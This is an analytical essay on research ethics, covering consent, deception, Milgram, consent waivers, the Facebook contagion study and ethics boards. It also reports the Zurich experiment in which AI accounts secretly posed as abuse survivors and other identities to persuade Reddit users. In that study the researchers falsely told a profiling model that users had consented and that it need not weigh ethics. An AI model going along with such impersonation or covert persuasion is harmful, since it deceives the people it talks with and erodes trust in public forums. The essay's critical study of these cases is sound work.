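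The Bandim Health Project, a University of Southern Denmark research group that has worked in Guinea-Bissau for over 40 years, saw the delay as a "unique window of opportunity". Until the new policy began, its researchers would randomly assign about 14,000 newborns to get the hepatitis B vaccine at birth or not. All would get the usual tuberculosis and polio vaccines at birth, and hepatitis B vaccine at 6, 10 and 14 weeks.

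The researchers accepted that the birth dose prevents hepatitis B. They wanted to know whether it also has "non-specific effects", meaning effects on a child's resistance to other infections or general health. The group believes that several vaccines have such effects, good or bad, and two observational studies had raised the possibility that hepatitis B vaccine affects boys' and girls' death rates differently. EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026) describes the main outcome in the January protocol as death from any cause, or a first hospital admission for infection, within 42 days of birth. The researchers also planned to follow the children for five years to look for eczema and developmental problems.

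The CDC awarded the group $1.6 million in December 2025. CIDRAP's *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical* reports that the grant was unsolicited and nobody else competed for it. The money came from a health department led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines. The same month, the CDC's vaccine advisers stopped recommending that all American babies get the birth dose.

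#### What the delay could cost

WHO estimates that more than 12% of adults in Guinea-Bissau have chronic hepatitis B, and other estimates are nearer 18%. If 12% of the mothers in the trial carried the virus, about 840 of the 7,000 babies in the delayed group would be born to carriers. The share of those babies infected at birth depends on how much virus is in the mother's blood. If it were one in ten, 84 would be infected, and the birth dose would have prevented about 59 to 80 of these infections. Around 90% of these preventable infections would be lifelong. CIDRAP's *CDC-funded hep B vaccine study in Africa suspended pending review, officials say* reports that 15–25% of chronically infected babies later die of the disease, which would mean roughly 8 to 18 early deaths from the delay.

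As with AZT, the result looks different if the trial is compared with no trial at all. The delayed group would then be no worse off, and the trial would prevent the same number of infections among the 7,000 babies who got the extra dose.

The researchers used this comparison in the Bandim Health Project's *Statement on Ethical Questions Raised*. They said that no child would receive fewer vaccines than under national policy, and that their teams would improve access to the other birth vaccines by working on weekends and holidays. They read the Declaration of Helsinki as leaving room for local conditions, and argued that national authorities should decide which designs suit their country. They also claimed clinical equipoise, which in their view requires doubt only about the vaccine's overall balance of benefit and harm, not about whether it prevents hepatitis B.

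WHO replied in February 2026 that "exploiting scarcity is not ethical". It said that a lack of resources can't justify withholding proven care inside a study, and that there was no credible sign of danger from the vaccine to justify the risk. It also objected that the original protocol did not even screen mothers and vaccinate exposed babies.

WHO has the better argument about scarcity. A shortage explains why a baby born in an ordinary ward in Bissau gets no birth dose. In the trial, a vaccinator standing next to the baby would have the vaccine but withhold it because a computer had assigned that baby to the other group. The dose costs less than a dollar, compared with $800 for the course of AZT. The AZT researchers were also looking for something that poor countries could afford, whereas Guinea-Bissau had already chosen the birth dose.

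The Bandim researchers are right that a vaccine proven to prevent its target disease can still do harm overall. But equipoise requires real disagreement among experts, and most of the doubt came from their own group. Cullinan (2026), in *Confusion Over ‘Cancellation’ of Controversial Hepatitis B Trial in Guinea-Bissau*, reports that a review of 13 Bandim trials, led by Henrik Støvring of Aarhus University, found they had failed to demonstrate non-specific effects for several other vaccines. The review also criticised the group for leaving main results unpublished and promoting favourable secondary ones.

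The statement also cited conflicting criticism as a sign of scientific uncertainty, since some critics accused the researchers of denying babies a vital vaccine and others accused them of giving babies a harmful one. But members of the public can hold opposite fears about a vaccine even when experts agree about it.

The design also had trouble meeting Freedman's second condition, that a trial should be able to settle the question. Hepatitis B takes decades to kill, so a comparison of deaths and admissions in the first 42 days, or even five years, would miss most of the benefit of the birth dose. The original trial was also only single-blind, with no placebo. The American paediatrician Paul Offit, whom Cullinan quotes, warned that investigators who knew which children had received the birth dose might find vague developmental problems in that group.

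Under the Declaration, none of this would matter if the delayed babies faced no extra risk of serious or irreversible harm, but under the original protocol they plainly did. The group defended the lack of screening partly by asking what it would owe to mothers who tested positive, and whether anyone could guarantee them long-term care. That is a real difficulty, but avoiding finding out which newborns need the vaccine does not seem to help them.

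#### How the trial ended

Guinea-Bissau's national ethics committee approved the original protocol on 5 November 2025, three weeks before a military coup. In January 2026 an official of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention announced that the trial was cancelled, the US health department said it was going ahead, and Guinea-Bissau's new health minister said he had suspended it for review. Health Policy Watch's *Suspended or cancelled* reports that the minister first said the ethics committee had not met about the trial, then said the committee lacked the technical resources to approve it.

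In February, Guinea-Bissau's foreign minister told Reuters that the trial was "not going to happen, period", according to CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*. The Danish university then put its own hold on the study. Its dean told CIDRAP that there might have been conflicts of interest in the local ethics approval (*Danish university places hold on controversial hepatitis B vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau*).

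The researchers revised the trial, and the August version of Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) adds a placebo and screening of mothers for hepatitis B and HIV. The national ethics committee approved the revision in July, the university's committee gave a favourable opinion in September, and the dean approved it on 7 October. Screening addresses the most serious objection if the babies of infected mothers are vaccinated immediately. Other babies would still face some risk, since a test can miss a mother's infection and a baby can catch the virus from someone else at home.

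The trial still needed the government's permission. On 13 October the health minister said that his ministry had not authorised the study as press reports described it. On 19 October police searched the group's offices in Bissau and seized hepatitis B vaccines. According to EconoTimes, the police said that the seizure did not in itself show anything wrong with the vaccines. On 21 October the lead researcher, Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, said that the trial would not go ahead because it lacked government approval. The police inquiry was continuing, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report of 5 November.

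The researchers had argued that Guinea-Bissau should decide for itself, and its government rejected the trial, overruling two ethics committees that had accepted the revised version. According to News Made Clear's *Guinea-Bissau rejects US-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial* (2026), the university says that the researchers never enrolled any babies, so no newborn went without the vaccine because of the trial, and none received the extra doses it would have provided. The same report cites WHO's representative in the country as saying that officials may bring forward the birth dose for all newborns to the first quarter of 2027.

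## When may researchers leave participants uninformed?

In the Boston ECMO trial, the parents of ten babies did not know there was a trial. Few studies hide that much, and hiding something from participants isn't always wrong. Whether it is wrong depends partly on why researchers need consent.

### What consent is for

The most familiar purpose of informed consent is to protect self-determination, people's right to decide what others do with their bodies and their time. The hospital patients who were injected with cancer cells could object on this ground even if the cells were harmless, because the physicians had made a decision that belonged to the patients.

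Consent also protects people. Each person knows things about her own health and circumstances that a researcher doesn't, and she can refuse a study that would be bad for her, as many of the men at Tuskegee might have done if they had known the truth. But if protection were consent's only purpose, nobody could object to a harmless secret study, and an ethics board that reliably rejected dangerous studies would make consent unnecessary.

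A third purpose is to maintain trust, including the trust of people who never take part in research. In 1954 researchers from the University of Chicago hid microphones in a jury room in Wichita, Kansas, to learn how jurors reason. The judge and lawyers had agreed, but the jurors did not know. Nobody showed that the recordings harmed a juror or changed a verdict, yet in 1956 Congress made it a crime to record a federal jury's deliberations. The law protects later jurors, who might speak less freely if they suspected someone was listening.

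*Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* (Dickert et al., 2017) lists seven functions of consent, including protecting participants from harm, respecting their self-determination and maintaining trust. It suggests that researchers should ask which functions matter in a particular study before deciding how to obtain consent. A harmless study that stays secret forever injures nobody and damages no trust, so the only objection is that it denies participants self-determination. A study that misleads people who have agreed to be misled may respect their self-determination and still be too dangerous.

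### Agreeing not to know

Blinding withholds the least information, and it can work even when researchers explain it very frankly. In *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (2002), Bruce Moseley and colleagues compared two common knee operations with a fake one, in which the surgeon only made small cuts in the skin. Each patient had to write in his own chart that he might get placebo surgery and that it would not help his arthritis. Of the 324 eligible patients, 144 refused to take part, which suggests that patients understood the offer. The trial still worked with the other 180, who did no better with real surgery than with the fake.

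Participants can also agree to be deceived. *Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (2004), by the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller, proposes a consent form warning people that the researchers will describe some parts of the study inaccurately and explain everything at the end. The researchers don't have to reveal the lie in advance. Anyone who dislikes being lied to can decline, so participants still choose whether to be deceived.

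Warning participants that they may be deceived could make them suspicious and spoil the results. Martin and Katz (2010) tested this in an experiment on pain and placebos, and found the placebo effect about as large with the warning as without it. That is encouraging, but it probably depends on how easily people can guess the lie. Someone who expects deception and then hears a stranger screaming behind a wall will readily suspect that the screams are staged.

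In the United States, the Common Rule exempts many brief, harmless behavioural studies of adults from most of its requirements. If researchers mislead participants about the nature or purpose of such a study, the study is exempt only if the participants agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware.

Two recent studies of persuasion by chatbots used more general warnings. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories. They disclosed in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, and they did not hide that participants were talking to an AI. Before participants left, the researchers gave a corrective debriefing to everyone who had heard the false claims.

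Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot, let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 1,422 of them to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The participants had consented to a study in which they might meet persuasive information, but the researchers did not tell them where it would come from.

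The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Four in ten people with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention basic income.

Asking for consent limited what this study could show. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the others probably ignored the email without weighing the ethics of persuasion, but people who join such a study may still differ from people who don't. The warning may also have put participants on their guard. Every group received it, so it should not have created a false difference between them, but it may have made the hidden persuasion look less effective than it would be among people who suspected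 nothing.

### Leaving things out

The Belmont commission accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions: the omission must be truly necessary for the research, any undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and researchers must have an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate and tell them the results. It held that researchers should never hide a risk to get people to cooperate, and should answer direct questions truthfully. It warned them not to confuse a disclosure that would ruin the study with one that would merely be inconvenient.

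Under these conditions, the researcher studying honesty may call his experiment a study of decision-making. The physicians in the cancer-cell case omitted the word "cancer" because patients might have refused, and the conditions would not have allowed that omission.

Omission and deception often occur in the same study. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), researchers told participants that they would see AI-generated answers but not that some were deliberately false. They also showed prewritten answers as if an AI were typing them live, which goes beyond omission because it creates a false belief. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers explained both the omission and the deception at the end.

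The difference between withholding information and lying matters less to the participant than it may seem, because both can mislead her. If she agrees to a "study of decision-making" that tests her honesty, she has formed a false belief, as the researcher intended. Withholding information is still preferable, mainly because it leaves her room to ask. If she asks whether the study is about honesty, the researcher has to tell her or admit that he can't say.

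### Lying first and explaining later

Psychologists who deceive participants normally debrief them by explaining the deception afterwards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study has significant value and no honest method is feasible. It requires researchers to explain the deception as early as possible, lets participants withdraw their data, and forbids deceiving people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

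*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a typical example, misled participants about help they were supposedly getting from an AI. Participants otherwise knew what the tasks involved, and after the researchers explained the deception, they got a second chance to withdraw their consent. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) showed people what looked like a live Reddit discussion, but the researchers had generated the posts with AI. Anything participants typed stayed inside the study, so no real forum was affected, and only people who had agreed to be in an experiment were deceived.

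When researchers have told participants something false about themselves, a simple debriefing can't be relied on to correct the belief. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. They then explained that the scores were unrelated to the students' performance. Students given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores did. A longer explanation, which also described how false beliefs outlast the evidence for them, removed most of the effect.

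Many experimental economists reject deception altogether. Their experiments depend on participants believing the rules and payments described to them, and each lie makes future participants less likely to believe any researcher. On this view, debriefing by one laboratory does not restore trust in the others.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with research on memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner", who was strapped into a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch that seemed to give the learner an electric shock, 15 volts stronger each time. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher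 wanted to stop, the experimenter urged him on with a series of four set phrases, ending with the claim that he had "no other choice".

Psychology students had predicted that about 1% of people would continue to the last switch, at 450 volts, but 26 of the 40 men (65%) did. Many sweated, trembled or laughed nervously, and three had uncontrollable seizures. Milgram wrote that one businessman became "a twitching, stuttering wreck" within twenty minutes.

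Diana Baumrind, another psychologist, objected in *Some Thoughts on Ethics of Research* (1964) that people arrive at a laboratory ready to trust and obey the experimenter, so he has a special duty not to use this against them. She doubted that a friendly talk at the end could undo the kind of distress Milgram reported. A participant might lose confidence in authorities he ought to be able to trust, and would have to live with what he had learned about himself. She also thought the laboratory was too peculiar a setting to explain obedience in Nazi Germany, which would reduce the scientific value meant to justify the distress.

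Milgram replied the same year with a follow-up survey. Of the about 92% of participants who answered, 84% said they were glad or very glad to have taken part, 15% were neutral, and just over 1% were sorry. A psychiatrist interviewed 40 participants about a year later and found no sign of lasting harm.

These figures are better than Baumrind's argument suggests, and they count against the idea that the experiments commonly did lasting damage. But the participants answered after Milgram had sent them a report on the research, and people like to think that an unpleasant experience was worthwhile. Being glad afterward also doesn't mean that they had consented. A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking has wronged her even if she is pleased with the result.

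Later work in Milgram's archive has weakened his defence. Gina Perry, in *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), listened to his recordings and interviewed former participants. She found that most participants across the series left their session without learning that the shocks were fake. Some went home believing that they had badly hurt a man, and found out the truth months later from the report. She also found that the experimenter often went beyond his script and pressed people harder than Milgram suggested in his publications.

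The archive raises scientific doubts too. In Milgram's own survey, only 56% of participants said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished test by one of Milgram's assistants and found that people who believed in the shocks were more likely to disobey. If so, the 65% obedience rate partly reflects how many people saw through the deception.

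Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) shows how much of the distress was avoidable. In Milgram's data from a similar version, 79% of the people who went past 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out, continued to the end, so Burger stopped everyone there. He also screened out people who seemed vulnerable, told the rest three times that they could leave and keep their money, and revealed the trick almost immediately. In his basic version, 70% were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's.

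Milgram could say in 1963 that nobody had foreseen how much participants would obey or how distressed they would become. But he tested more than twenty variations on about 780 people, and after the first few groups he knew what the rest would go through, so he could not say the same about the later experiments. Even if participants had agreed in advance to be deceived, that agreement would not have covered being told that they couldn't stop.

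### When a board may waive consent

Milgram's participants at least knew that they were in an experiment. With a waiver, an ethics board can allow a study whose subjects don't know even that. Under the Common Rule, the board must find that:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
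- if it uses identifiable data or specimens, they could not practicably do it with anonymous ones
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare
- where appropriate, the subjects will get relevant information afterwards

The clearest case for leaving participants uninformed is research on old medical records. If a researcher compares two hip implants using 50,000 files from the past twenty years, many of the patients will have died or moved. Those she could reach would be a skewed sample, since the patients with the worst outcomes are the hardest to find. The main risk to patients is a breach of privacy, which she can reduce by protecting the files.

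The regulation doesn't define "practicably". Under a loose reading, any study could qualify if asking for consent would make it slower or more expensive. The fourth condition is also puzzling, because if people have a right to decide whether to be studied, every waiver affects that right. Boards must be assuming that the right is weaker when the intrusion is small. That is reasonable when a researcher counts hip operations in a database, but less obviously so when a researcher tries to change what people think or feel.

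A different exception, in force since 1996, covers emergency research and allows more than minimal risk. A patient whose heart has stopped can't consent, and there may be no time to find a relative. The exception applies only to life-threatening conditions for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The study must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit, and researchers must try to reach a relative if the time available for treatment allows it. They must also consult the communities where the study will take place, announce it publicly before and after, and set up an independent data monitoring committee.

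These conditions compensate sensibly for the missing consent. The requirement of direct benefit helps protect patients, and the public announcements help preserve trust. Nothing replaces the patient's own choice, though a community meeting may reveal whether people like the patient would object.

The exception has produced useful trials. In one that Robert Silbergleit and colleagues reported in 2012, paramedics treated 893 people who were having prolonged seizures and could not be asked for consent. Every patient received an active drug. Some got one injected into the thigh muscle, and others got the usual one through a vein, which is hard to find in someone who is convulsing. The seizures had stopped before arrival at hospital in 73% of the first group and 63% of the second.

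The PolyHeme trial is harder to defend. Between 2003 and 2006, ambulance crews in American cities gave either salt water or an experimental blood substitute to injured people in shock. This met the conditions in the ambulance, since crews usually carry no blood. But the hospitals kept giving the substitute for up to 12 hours, when real blood was available and known to work. Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson (2006) pointed out in an open letter to ethics boards that existing treatment was not unsatisfactory at that stage. Residents who objected to the trial could wear a special bracelet, but this did little to protect people who hadn't heard of it. Of the 714 patients, 13% of those assigned to the substitute died within a month, compared with 10% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest a benefit.

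### The Facebook experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw in order to find out whether emotions spread between people online. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. Facebook left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. For control groups, it left out the same share of posts at random.

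The users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were far too small to notice in a single person.

The paper stated that agreeing to Facebook's data policy, as every user does on joining, was informed consent. That claim is very weak. The policy did not describe the study, and reporters found that Facebook had added the word "research" to it four months after the experiment. No ethics board reviewed the manipulation either. Two of the three researchers had been at Cornell University, which decided that it had nothing to review because they had worked only with results. Facebook was a private company outside the Common Rule. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study might not have been fully consistent with the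 principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

Defenders replied that Facebook's software always decides which posts people see, and that nobody had known how this affected their mood. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer and other ethicists argued in *Nature* in 2014 that condemning the study would encourage companies to experiment in secret or not check the effects of their products at all. This is a fair point about incentives. A company that made the same change to every user's feed without measuring the effects would have exposed 1.3 billion people to the same risk.

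But it doesn't explain why Facebook couldn't tell people. A board might well have agreed that the risk was minimal and that asking first would have spoiled the result. It would then have had to consider the last condition for a waiver, which concerns informing participants afterwards. Facebook could have sent a message to all 689,003 users at almost no cost, but the published paper doesn't mention one. Some of the users may have been depressed that week, and an average over hundreds of thousands of people can't show what happened to them.

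### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich went further than Facebook by having AI systems argue with people who thought they were talking to other people. The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

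The researchers described the design in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous summary of their results. They assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of AI reply. The generic version used only the post. For the personalised version, a second AI first read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third version came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. In each case an AI judge picked the best of 16 drafts, and a semi-automated account posted it after waiting at least ten minutes.

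| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

These are large differences, but the comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison among the AI replies. The researchers did not assign any posts to human writers, so the human figure comes from whoever happened to reply. They replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because users had deleted the rest. Profiling each user, the most intrusive part of the design, raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

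404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which the AI accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a black man critical of Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used another AI model to classify 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. In about 43% of them, the account claimed some first-person identity, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience. The Zurich researchers said that one of them checked every comment for harmful content, so they presumably saw these claims and approved them.

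The researchers also lied to the AI. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, their instructions to the profiling model said that the users had given informed consent and that the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

#### Approval and outcome

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But according to the university's account in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators about the study only after they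 had collected the data.

The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the study was crucial because the topic mattered to society, and that disclosure would have made it unfeasible. At first the university, which had formally warned the lead researcher, told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

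The researchers were judging the importance of their own study, but they were right that if users had known which replies came from an AI, the study would have measured people's attitudes to AI as well as the strength of the AI's arguments.

That doesn't show that the researchers had to tell people nothing. The moderators could have announced that some accounts would belong to researchers for the next few months and let members opt out. This might have made everyone more suspicious, but of human and AI replies alike. If the moderators had refused, the researchers would have had to look elsewhere. The moderators told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but objected to people "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data".

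The distinction between observing and manipulating people is useful, although observing them can also cause harm. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its authors retracted after their use of public posts distressed the community they had studied. It also cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned anything like an ethics board.

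It is hard to establish whether the Zurich study hurt anyone. An abuse survivor who confided in an apparent fellow survivor and later learned it was software could reasonably feel humiliated. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, argued that the main damage was to the forum, which can't function if members suspect they are debating bots. No individual could have consented to that damage on the forum's behalf. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore suggest that future rules require consultation with communities and prohibit impersonation in places meant for debate.

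### AI papers under peer review

A team led by the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia faced a similar problem at about the same time. They had built the AI Scientist, a system that carries out computer experiments and writes papers about them, and wanted to know whether its papers could pass peer review. Reviewers might judge a paper differently if they knew it came from an AI.

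In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe submitting three AI-written papers among the 43 submitted to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They first obtained permission from the workshop's organisers, the conference's leaders and the university's ethics board. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-written. The team limited the number to three to avoid overburdening the reviewers, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025).

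One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew all three, as it had agreed beforehand, so no AI paper took a place from a human author. The result is modest, because the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, the team had chosen the three most promising papers, and there was never a final decision on the successful one. The organisers thought they would very probably have accepted it.

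*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier technical report, states in one sentence that reviewers learned of the experiment only after the review, which conflicts with this account. But it also twice describes telling them in advance. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers learned only afterwards which papers the AI had written.

Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, also sent AI-generated papers to ICLR workshops, but without telling the organisers or asking the reviewers, according to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025). Academics complained that the companies were using reviewers as unpaid test subjects. The possible harm was only a few wasted hours, so this complaint is about self-determination. Reviewers donate their time to help colleagues and may not want to spend it testing a company's product.

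The AI Scientist team hid only which papers were AI-generated, and the reviewers had agreed not to be told. The Zurich researchers hid the experiment, the use of AI, the profiling and the false identities. Their question was harder to study openly, since a workshop organiser can brief a short list of reviewers, while a forum has millions of members who come and go. But that difficulty explains only some of what they hid, because they could have tested AI arguments without having the AI pose as a rape survivor.

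### How much do people understand?

Many trial participants do not understand what they agreed to, which weakens the argument that their consent justifies blinding. *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (Tam et al., 2015) combined 103 studies that had tested participants' knowledge. About 76% understood that they could leave at any time, and 67% understood the risks. Only 53% understood what a placebo was, and 52% understood that chance would decide their treatment. The figures had not improved in thirty years.

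A more recent review, *The Reality of Informed Consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), found worse understanding. Participants were most likely to understand that taking part was voluntary and that they could withdraw, but only a small minority understood placebos, randomisation or the risks. The studies in both reviews used different questions and pass marks, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Some participants may also have understood when they consented but forgotten by the time they were tested.

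Consent is even less informed online. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause. This is a strong argument against treating acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent to an experiment.

Researchers can improve participants' understanding. Nishimura and colleagues (2013) reviewed 54 attempts to do so and found that better-written forms and longer conversations helped most, while videos and other multimedia helped less reliably. Moseley's patients had to write out what placebo surgery meant for them, either in their own words or by copying a statement by hand, so they probably understood it better than most people who sign a form.

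Consent still has value when participants understand a study poorly. Someone who doesn't understand randomisation may still know that she can refuse, which gives her some control and protection. But poor understanding weakens the claim that participants in a blinded trial have chosen to be kept uninformed. If only half of them know that they might get a placebo, the other half are closer to people in a study with incomplete disclosure, even though the researchers told them about the placebo.

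### Do people object to experiments as such?

Researchers who leave people uninformed often say that those people would not have minded. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, with 5,873 participants in 16 studies. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that he prints it on the doctors' badges, others that he hangs it on posters, and others that he assigns patients at random to doctors with badges or rooms with posters and keeps whichever works better. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy alone. They responded similarly in several other settings, including the design of self-driving cars and efforts to reduce poverty.

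If neither policy is objectionable, it seems irrational to object to finding out which is better. Participants' comments suggested several reasons for objecting, including a belief that experiments need consent while policies don't, a dislike of leaving treatment to chance, and an assumption that the director should already know which policy is better.

In *Critical Condition* (2020), Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn asked people about experiments run by companies. People found an experiment about as acceptable as the policies it tested, or somewhat more acceptable than the worst of them. When they accepted all the policies, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent.

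The three also showed how averages could make people seem to dislike experiments. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 3, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 4. If everyone rates the experiment the same as the policy they like less, it averages 3, although no one rates it lower than both policies.

Meyer's group answered this objection in 2020 by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment. Some still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, which averaging can't explain. But Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis reported in 2023 that the aversion to experiments does not appear to generalise. It is probably real in some settings, such as hospitals, and weak or absent in many others.

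The two findings suggest different reasons why users objected to the Facebook experiment. If Mislavsky and his colleagues are right, users objected to Facebook making people sadder, and would have objected just as much if it had done so to everyone without measuring the result. A company would then have little to fear from announcing an experiment if its users would accept every version of it. If Meyer's group is right, users may have objected to being experimented on, even though they accepted a feed that an algorithm was already filtering. A company that announces an experiment may then lose participants, but people who would rather not take part are entitled to refuse, even if their reasons are poor.

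## Do ethics boards protect people, and at what cost?

An ethics board usually decides whether researchers may ask people to join a study. It can refuse a study that many people would gladly join or approve one that misleads every participant. Supporters credit boards with helping to end the abuses of the 1950s and 1960s. Some critics think that boards, by slowing medical research, now cause more deaths than they prevent.

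### One protocol through review

Suppose the researchers planning the 200-person migraine trial send their protocol to a university's board. Someone must first decide how much review it needs. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the levels of review. An anonymous survey about headaches would be exempt, though federal guidance says the investigator should not make that decision. A study with no more than minimal risk, such as one that only reads patients' records, may get expedited review by one experienced member. The migraine trial tests a new drug, so it needs the full board. A majority of the members must meet to discuss it, including at least one who is not a scientist.

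The board then considers what the trial would do to the patients. The drug may have side effects, half of the patients will go three months without effective treatment, and some blood tests will serve only the research. Members ask whether the researchers could get the same answer with less risk, and whether the remaining risk is reasonable given what patients and medicine could gain. No formula settles this, and sensible people can disagree about how many extra headaches are acceptable to find out whether a drug works.

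Boards usually ask for changes rather than reject a study. Here the board might insist that patients be allowed a painkiller during a bad attack, and ask the researchers to exclude people with heart disease and describe existing drugs more clearly in the consent form.

Once the board approves the trial, the researchers can enrol patients. They need the board's permission for later changes, unless a change is needed to remove an immediate danger. They must also report unexpected problems. The board reviews the trial again at least once a year, but it rarely sends anyone to watch, so it depends heavily on what the researchers tell it.

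### Why the researchers don't decide for themselves

A researcher needs results for her career, and she probably believes in an idea she has spent years on. Even if she is honest, she is a poor judge of whether the answer is worth a risk to somebody else. At Tuskegee, the Public Health Service judged the value of its own study for forty years. Curran explains that the 1966 federal rule on research grants was meant to secure an "independent determination" instead.

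Boards are only partly independent. Members of a university's board usually work for the institution that wants the grant. Commercial boards don't have that tie, but they charge for their reviews, and a dissatisfied customer can go to another board. GAO found that the share of research on certain experimental drugs reviewed by commercial boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers reduced the number of these boards.

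In 2009 GAO reported that it had sent three commercial boards a plan for testing a medical device that didn't exist. One board approved the plan, and later closed. Three boards are too few to give a failure rate. GAO also registered a made-up ethics board with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees boards. HHS replied that it did not check whether registrations were true.

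### One study, many boards

Ethics boards can reach different decisions about the same study, which suggests that they don't all apply the same standard. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Lee Green and colleagues (2006) described seeking approval for one observational study at 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the process, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

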